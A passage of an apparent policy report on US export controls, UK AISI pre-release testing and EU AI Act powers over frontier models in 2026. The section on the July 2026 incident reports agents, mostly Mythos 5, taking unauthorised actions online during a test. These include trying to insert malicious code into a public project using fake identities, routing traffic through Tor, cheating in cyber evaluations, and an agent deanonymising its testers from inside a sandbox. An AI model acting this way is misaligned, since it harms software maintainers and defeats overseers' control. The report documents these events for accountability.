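The order did not name Mythos Preview, the older model. Cisco and Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, confirmed to Bloomberg that they still had access to it, though it was unclear how Anthropic decided which partners could continue. ENISA had been invited but lost its place before it started.

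### How access came back

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he was satisfied with the safeguards for "certain trusted partners", whom he listed in an annex. They were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. The letter also covered the foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic. It left the restriction on Fable 5 in place, as IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) noted.

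For those few days, a French citizen employed by an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but the French government could not. The Commerce Department had evidently concluded that an American employer could be responsible for its foreign staff, and no foreign government had an equivalent arrangement.

| Period in 2026 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Glasswing partners | A small number of Glasswing partners | The public |
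| 12 to 26 June | At least some existing partners | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | At least some existing partners | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies | No customers |
| From 1 July | Glasswing partners | Approved US organisations, with others under discussion | The public |

Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. In his letter, quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), he relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on the release of current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

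Fable 5 went back on sale around the world the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly outside the United States. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to extend the model to the wider group of American and international Glasswing partners, but it said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to do so.

Anthropic also promised the US government more than it had before. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and its staff will work alongside them. It will also provide computing power for their research and show them its reports on hostile activity before publication. Anthropic made no such promises to other governments in the announcement. The episode that cut off foreign users therefore left American testers in a better position than they had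 in May.

### What counts as an export

American export law covers information as well as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". If a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats the company as having sent them to India.

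Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter. BIS normally publishes a list of what it controls, but it can also send a company one of these letters, which requires a licence at once and without public consultation. BIS had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, but how plausible depends on what the government was controlling. The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mostly affect the company's foreign employees.

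The regulations are harder to apply to the model's answers. They define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and they control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore count as an export. But most answers have nothing to do with hacking, so the government could justify a ban on all of them only by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous ones.

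Access to the running model is the most doubtful case. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to cover remote access to controlled technology. This suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not adequately cover such access. The bill had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

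Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical than Rozenshtein. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a Fable user sees only answers, not the weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The essay also notes that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but restricted every foreigner and identified no such use.

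Commerce could answer that access amounts to release because of the risk of distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though people can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic itself has reported make Commerce's argument a little stronger than this comparison suggests, but a ban on every foreign user goes well beyond what is needed to stop them.

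A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the legal question unsettled.

The government once had a specific control on model weights, which the Biden administration included in the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule, and did not enforce it. BIS did not formally remove the control until a new regulation took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

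The US government would have a weak legal case for stopping a foreign institute from testing a model through an API, and a much stronger one for stopping a developer from handing over the weights. It could therefore most easily forbid the deepest access, which developers are already most reluctant to give. In practice, even a weak case may be enough to prevent API testing, because few companies would risk criminal penalties to find out whether a judge agreed with them.

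### Was the order justified?

Sacks defended the order as a last resort. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks also said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. If that account is right, officials had reason to act quickly, because Fable 5 was already on public sale and each day gave attackers more time to find the same method.

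Anthropic's best evidence against this comes from tests it ran afterwards. It gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit one of them. These are Anthropic's own results, and they cover only what Amazon reported. A more persistent attacker might have got further with the same method. Still, the government has published nothing to show that Fable 5 provided abilities that other models lacked.

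Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extremely strong. The two accounts are compatible, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. CAISI has not published findings that outsiders could use to judge either account.

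The dispute led Anthropic to train a new filter. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It is hard to see why training it required cutting off foreign governments, or why an American with the same jailbreak would have been less dangerous than a foreign user.

Members of Congress from both parties objected to the way Commerce had acted. Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to have the restriction lifted. They also asked whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 statute requires for controls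 on emerging technology.

Kessler told the July hearing that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review export licence applications. This makes it easier for Commerce to stop a foreign government from using a model than for that government to get permission. Stopping it takes one letter from Commerce, while a licence application can involve all four departments and has no published standard for the decision.

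Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks both a standard process for judging such risks and any proportionate response to them. Even in June, Commerce could have issued a narrower order that restricted only the countries named in the regulation it cited, or that exempted governments that had agreed to protect the model.

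Other critics thought the order did more harm than good abroad. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, called it "baffling" that the government would loosen controls on chips for China while keeping models from close allies, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the order was delaying defensive work.

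Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order pushed foreign users towards Chinese and open models. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and that a Japanese laboratory advertised a model free of export-control risk. The timing of GLM-5.2 proves little, because a frontier model takes much longer than a day to build, but the marketing suggests that competitors saw an opening. Graylin and Rosenwasser also claim that a ban on foreign nationals shuts out most of the American laboratories' engineers, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the problem, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them.

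### A permission that Washington can withdraw

When a member of Congress asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The executive order's testing scheme is formally voluntary, but a company that declines to take part has to consider whether it will get a letter like the one Anthropic received. The government may not need to send many such letters. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that OpenAI staggered the launch of GPT-5.6 in June because of government concerns. The White House's objection in April also had no legal force. In September the administration made a request about British testers.

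Foreign governments therefore have to satisfy the US government as well as the developer, and India has held talks in Washington. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls so that countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have adopted a general licensing rule for access to models or a scheme that treats allied governments as trusted partners. The BIS regulation of November deals with remote access to advanced chips and servers. It requires licences for hardware going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries, but it does not restrict who can query an American model.

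The regulation may still matter for models. BIS had long advised that supplying computing power over the internet was a service, and so outside export law. WilmerHale's lawyers see the new rule as a significant exception to that advice and doubt that Congress has authorized all of it. If the rule survives, Commerce will find it easier to argue that it can license access to models too. Until Congress or a court decides whether it can, an American developer that promises a foreign government early access cannot guarantee that the access will last.

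## The United Kingdom: early access withheld and restored

UK AISI had been testing American models before release for more than two years when the Commerce Department's June order cut it off along with every other foreign user. By late July it was testing Mythos 5 again. But on 1 September Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the institute. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them. The White House dropped the request in October.

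### Why developers trusted the institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can't force a company to hand over a model, so it has to offer something the company wants. It was testing unreleased models by February 2024, according to the dated updates on its website. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that AISI had evaluated more than 30 advanced models, some of them open, by December 2025. In May 2026, a minister told the House of Commons that AISI was "one of the only labs in the world" to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

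The best-documented reason for the UK AI Security Institute's access is the skill of its staff. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. Anthropic also found that testers discovered more complex flaws by working with a system over a long period than in a single evaluation. At critical stages, it communicated daily with the government testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and attracting top technical staff on government pay.

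The budget probably matters to a company mainly because it pays for those people and their computers. A tester with little money would struggle to keep specialists working on one system for months.

Britain's work with the United States is also well documented. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. According to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, the British institute then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June and shared the results with its American counterpart. The American institute did not have its own agreement with Anthropic until August. It then planned to work with the British institute on its safety advice to developers, Jackson reported. By the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5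 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

We can infer fairly safely that this helped, even if no company has said so. A developer already sending a model to one institute would get feedback informed by both, and it could expect the American government to approve of the other recipient.

British ministers have also been discreet about the institute's work. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether it had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies with secret launch dates would welcome that answer, but it also means outsiders cannot tell how often developers had turned the institute down before September 2026.

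The institute has well-documented links to the security services. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's new name reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Narayan said in another written answer, published by Parallel Parliament in March 2026, that the institute worked with the national security community. It has also published work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, on how defenders can use frontier models. These links give the institute knowledge of real threats that a university laboratory would lack. They may also have reassured companies that its staff could keep secrets, but their effect on developers is not well documented.

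However, the institute's own systems are not fully secure. In April 2026, it reported an experiment with an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools. Staff put the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it, and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

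### The testing incident of July 2026

Three months later, agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times, using seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test, and the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

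In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of lasting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. The institute ran that model 43 times, so it misbehaved in about one run in five. That rate is not a reliable guide to other settings, because the runs affected one another. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a badly written prompt had also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route.

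The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and they did not break out of their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the technical report that the institute had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute had no system for watching the agents as they worked. Security staff did not notice until 28 July, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

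The institute had reason to be careful, because earlier in July its engineers had used frontier models to search its research platform for configuration mistakes, and a week before the incident it had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. The institute says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It has since promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

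On 1 October the institute published an update on its security changes, and on 23 October an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. The analysis treats the behaviour as an alignment failure, meaning that the model acted in ways its makers did not intend, and also draws lessons about oversight. That seems fair. The institute set up the test badly, but nobody asked Mythos 5 to deceive a volunteer, and in some runs it misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic has said it will also assess the transcripts, and the institute planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

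A less experienced tester could easily make the same mistakes and would probably take longer to notice them. When Claude models broke into real companies during tests at Irregular, nobody noticed from April until late July. UK AISI caught its incident within about three days because it had security staff watching its network. A new institute with a dozen researchers and no security staff might find out only when a victim complained.

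But the danger comes mainly from tests that give a model tools or an internet connection. A new tester that only puts questions to a model through an API, without giving it either, can't cause an incident like this one. New testers can also copy the controls that UK AISI adopted afterwards. The incident is a good reason to start new testers on simpler work rather than refuse them altogether.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

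Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved members of Project Glasswing. The Financial Times soon reported that UK AISI had not received it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

Anthropic's announcement said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The restriction therefore prevented British companies from using the model for defence and the institute from testing it.

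Anthropic gave no further reason. Doubts about British security are unlikely to explain the decision, even though Anthropic's model had caused most of the trouble at the institute five weeks earlier, because the company left out every foreign organisation, including those that had never tested a model.

A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared the start of a trend. Some in Whitehall suspected that Anthropic was acting at Washington's request but could not confirm it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the newspaper's report.

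In a letter published in September, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the loss to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to The Indian Express, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Byrne (2026) had complained on 7 September, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that the committee had been trying to meet the institute for almost two months.

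OpenAI acted differently in the same week. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. On 28 September the institute published a finding that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

A Politico report on 24 September likely explains the missing Anthropic model. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before sharing them with the institute. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems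 were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American and that the government had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

The security argument is stronger for defensive-use access than for evaluation access. If a hundred foreign companies get a model that finds software flaws, one of them may leak it, and American agencies would want to repair their systems before that happens. UK AISI, by contrast, was a single recipient that had already tested several such models. The July incident would have given the official a more specific reason for caution, but the official did not mention it in the published remarks.

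The claim that this had always been the policy is harder to reconcile with the institute's earlier access. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among "only a handful of organisations" with Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute also had early access to Astra. American agencies may have finished with those models first, in which case the policy only delayed British access. If they had not, the policy was new or the government had applied it inconsistently.

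Even a short delay can keep the UK from testing a model before release. President Trump's June executive order lets the US government have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If American agencies used all 30 days and the developer launched the model the next day, the British would have no time to test it beforehand.

The order of events is also uncertain. Some accounts say that the White House's request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic was withholding it by 1 September, and Politico's report came more than three weeks later. The White House may have made the request long before the press heard of it. Anthropic may also have been cautious without being asked, because it had to shut down two models in June.

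The number of models the institute missed is unclear. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, took Politico's report to mean that the institute would not get these models either. Ministers have never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

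| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did UK AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes, according to a minister |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Press reports suggest not, but ministers have not confirmed it |

### The October reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give the institute early access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* notes that the newspaper credited Narayan's lobbying for the change. The president's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

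Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", but he didn't name the others. Argon is a Google model, and Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the White House request. His example therefore doesn't show that either company had started sending models again, or that the institute now had Mythos 5.1.

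He said that Britain had worked closely with the US government to keep its early access, and partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country dependent on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, according to Bloomberg's report, republished by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

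None of these reports mentions a written agreement. They indicate that the American government has stopped objecting, which leaves each developer free to share or withhold a model. They don't say whether American agencies still get access first, or what would happen if the White House objected to sharing a particular model.

A written agreement might not have protected Britain. The 2024 agreement between the two institutes covered shared access to models, and it did not prevent the September request. A written promise would still help a little, since the White House would have to break it openly, but it would have to bind the White House as well as the American institute.

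News outlets do not appear to have reported another refusal by early December. On 12 November Britain and Norway said they intended to cooperate more closely on AI. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, UK AISI and its Norwegian counterpart would share good practice in testing, with help from the two countries' cyber agencies, and exchange knowledge about advanced models. The statement does not promise to get Norway a model to test, and the models belong to American companies.

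### Skill and American consent

British officials could argue that their institute earned its access, and its early history supports that argument. It was testing unreleased models about two months before it signed its agreement with the American institute, and half a year before the American institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies took part voluntarily, and good relations with Washington can't explain why they chose Britain in particular. Canada and Australia are also close intelligence allies with their own institutes, but neither received Mythos Preview for testing in April 2026.

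The events of 2026 make American consent look more important. The institute had Mythos 5 before launch in June but did not get Mythos 5.1 in September, though nothing suggests it had become less skilled in between. The Commerce Department had made no exception for it in June either. The institute published its security improvements ten days before the reversal, but press reports attribute the reversal to a minister's lobbying and a royal summit.

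British access seems to have depended at first only on the companies' consent, and Washington then encouraged the arrangement by signing the 2024 agreement. The need for American consent became a separate barrier once the Trump administration showed that it was willing to refuse.

UK AISI's skill may help it with the White House as well as with developers, because CAISI has far less money and American agencies would lose a source of free expert testing if they shut the British out. Neither that argument nor better security would persuade an administration that objects to foreign involvement in principle. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

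British ministers have been preparing for another refusal. Before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean, according to the Financial Times, as reported by Minval Politika. In his October speech, Narayan planned to argue that Britain must build more of its own technology if it wants a greater say in how AI develops.

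## The European Union: a legal power to inspect models

Britain's institute relies on the consent of AI companies and, since 2026, of the White House, whereas the European Union has legal powers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission (the EU's executive) demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. But they mainly cover models already on the European market, so they are of little use to officials who want to test a model before its release. The EU did obtain Mythos 5 in September, but through negotiation.

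### What the Commission may demand

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Article 53 of the Act requires developers to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

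Officials normally start by requesting documents under Article 91, which lets the Commission ask a developer for its documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states, if the documents are insufficient or if the office wants to investigate systemic risks to the Union. The office therefore doesn't need to suspect a developer of breaking the law before inspecting a frontier model.

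Article 92 mentions access through an API and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the detailed rules the Commission adopted on 20 July, goes much further. It lets the Commission ask for the weights, for access to the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. The Commission can get all the access the developer gives its own employees. This white-box access is deeper than anything OpenAI described giving UK AISI. The Commission can also order a developer to stop logging the Commission's sessions, while UK AISI has to ask.

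Each demand must suit the purpose of the evaluation. An official investigating a model's hacking ability could probably justify demanding a version without safeguards, but would find it harder to justify taking a copy of the weights. The Commission must also give its reasons and set a deadline.

AI Office staff can inspect a model themselves or appoint independent experts. Before choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could make recruitment difficult, because much of the experience in testing frontier models is at firms that developers hire. Irregular, for example, has run tests for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, and the Commission can appoint members of its own scientific panel directly. The developer can object to an expert but has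 no veto.

A developer that obstructs an evaluation or ignores a request for information risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million. In an emergency, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the European market if it finds preliminary evidence of an infringement.

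### How the Act protects secrets

*Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code, except in cases listed in the EU's trade-secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it.

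Outside experts have the same duties. The Commission must check their information security before appointing them and can dismiss them if that security proves inadequate. Developers submit documents through a dedicated platform, EU SEND.

If the Commission moves towards fining a company, that company has a right to see the evidence, which may include its competitors' documents. Private tests do not create this risk. To limit it, the Commission can give unredacted copies only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass them on to the company. If the Commission asks a company to mark the confidential parts of a document and the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the whole document as non-confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if it finds an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a week to object.

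These protections are more detailed than those in a typical memorandum of understanding, and they bind the Commission by law. They are much less detailed on computer security. Article 78 requires adequate cybersecurity measures, but neither it nor the July regulation sets a technical standard for the computers officials would use to handle a model. A developer might trust the Commission not to publish its secrets willingly but still worry that someone could steal them from the Commission.

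The power to stop logging adds to that worry, because developers use logs to spot distillation or a stolen login. The regulation allows logging to be stopped only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so the two sides could perhaps agree to keep basic records of who connected and when.

### Models outside the European market

The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time. A developer can do this through an API, a download or a cloud service. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that "making available" covers any supply in the course of commercial activity, whether or not customers pay.

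The definition sets no minimum number of customers. A restricted release to a few European companies could therefore meet it, and in June Anthropic began offering Mythos Preview to organisations in several EU countries. The Commission has a second route to Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, a product Anthropic sells to the public. If the AI Office demanded the same access to Fable 5 that Anthropic's employees have, it might get to examine much the same system. No court has decided whether a version with fewer safeguards counts as the same model.

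The inspection power is harder to apply to models still in development, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang Ying, in a Chinese-language essay for *Internet Law Review* (2026), argues that these provisions leave a gap in the law's coverage of the models that caused the summer's security incidents, which developers were still testing. UK AISI does its pre-release work at this same stage, before models go on the market.

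There is a good argument, however, that the AI Act covers some unreleased models that developers already use internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model counts as on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system that it sells or puts into service. The exemption for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* also counts models used in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that a developer uses to screen European customers' conversations for misuse might count under this reading.

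The AI evaluator Apollo Research points out a weakness in this argument. The article that sets the Act's scope mentions placing general-purpose models on the market but not putting them into service. A developer could therefore argue that using a model only inside the company does not trigger the Act. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, so a court could agree.

| Situation | Example | Can the Commission demand access under Article 92? |
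|---|---|---|
| General sale in the EU | Fable 5 | Yes |
| Restricted release that includes European organisations | Mythos 5 from September | Probably |
| Restricted release that excludes Europe | Mythos 5.1 in September | Probably not, unless the same underlying model is on sale in Europe |
| Internal use by the developer | An unreleased model that screens customers' conversations | Disputed |
| Training and pre-release testing | A model that UK AISI tests before launch | Probably not |

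Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with new developments and said its rules covered a model's life cycle, according to an Arabic-language report by Arab48 on 11 October. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

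Virkkunen's view is more convincing on the developer's duties than on the Commission's right of access. Once a model is on the market, officials can ask how the company tested it before launch and what went wrong, but that doesn't give them a right to run their own tests before launch. If a developer never offers a model in Europe, officials may not even be able to ask those questions.

### The search for access to Mythos

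The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the Commission had to ask for access. By 11 May it had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access. Anthropic also missed a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

OpenAI was more forthcoming. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who leads its work with governments, wrote to the Commission offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, the offer was part of an EU Cyber Action Plan for businesses and governments, which included security briefings from OpenAI's engineers. Osborne said the purpose was to help defend European institutions and infrastructure, which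 describes defensive-use access. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the offer would also let officials monitor the model's deployment.

Schaefer wrote that OpenAI had already shared the model, but Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) describes an offer still under discussion. Regnier said on 11 May that the Commission had not decided which body would get access. The candidates were the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department.

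The choice mattered because the AI Office, which enforces the Act, would need evaluation access, while ENISA, which helps Europe defend its networks, would mostly want defensive-use access. They would also have different security needs, because the AI Office might hold a version with fewer safeguards, whereas ENISA could use the same version as other partners but would need to protect the list of flaws it found.

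Politico asked what safeguards the Commission would put in place, since access could become a security risk. According to The Decoder, Regnier said only that the Commission would take the necessary precautions. A developer could not have assessed Europe's security from that answer.

Doubts about the AI Office's capacity may also have counted against it. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* cites a Politico report that some of the office's own officials thought it had too few staff and too little authority to handle a major crisis. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted skilled testers with a low risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with UK AISI, which had a track record. Law was guessing at Anthropic's motives from outside the company, but his guess fits its choice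 of testers in April.

Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Around that time, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides then had to agree on how to guarantee "secure access" on the European side. An ENISA source told her that access was not yet confirmed.

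### Whether ENISA had access before September

Accounts of what happened next differ. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (25 June), which summarises a Bloomberg article, says Anthropic gave ENISA access to Mythos at the start of June. Other Bloomberg reporting from that month says ENISA was invited but lost its place before starting, when the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's newest models.

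ENISA almost certainly did not have working access in June. PYMNTS's own source had described only an offer, and PYMNTS probably treated an announced place in Project Glasswing as access already in use. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a later Bloomberg report published by Business Standard, says the proposal in late May led to months of argument over the type and scope of ENISA's access.

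The American order complicated unfinished talks. A senior EU policymaker discussed it on a trip to Washington in June, and Virkkunen said she had also raised it with the Trump administration. After the Commerce Department lifted its controls, foreign institutions still had to wait for access to Mythos. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that Anthropic had given ENISA Mythos 5, three months after the model's release to selected partners.

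He said ENISA was "testing" the model, which could mean either evaluating its safety or using it to search for flaws in European software. The agency's role and Anthropic's original offer suggest the second. ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1.

ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models by then, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). At least one American developer had therefore found ENISA's arrangements good enough. Anthropic may have had stricter requirements or a riskier version to protect, but ENISA's security probably doesn't fully explain the delay.

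### Enforcement since August

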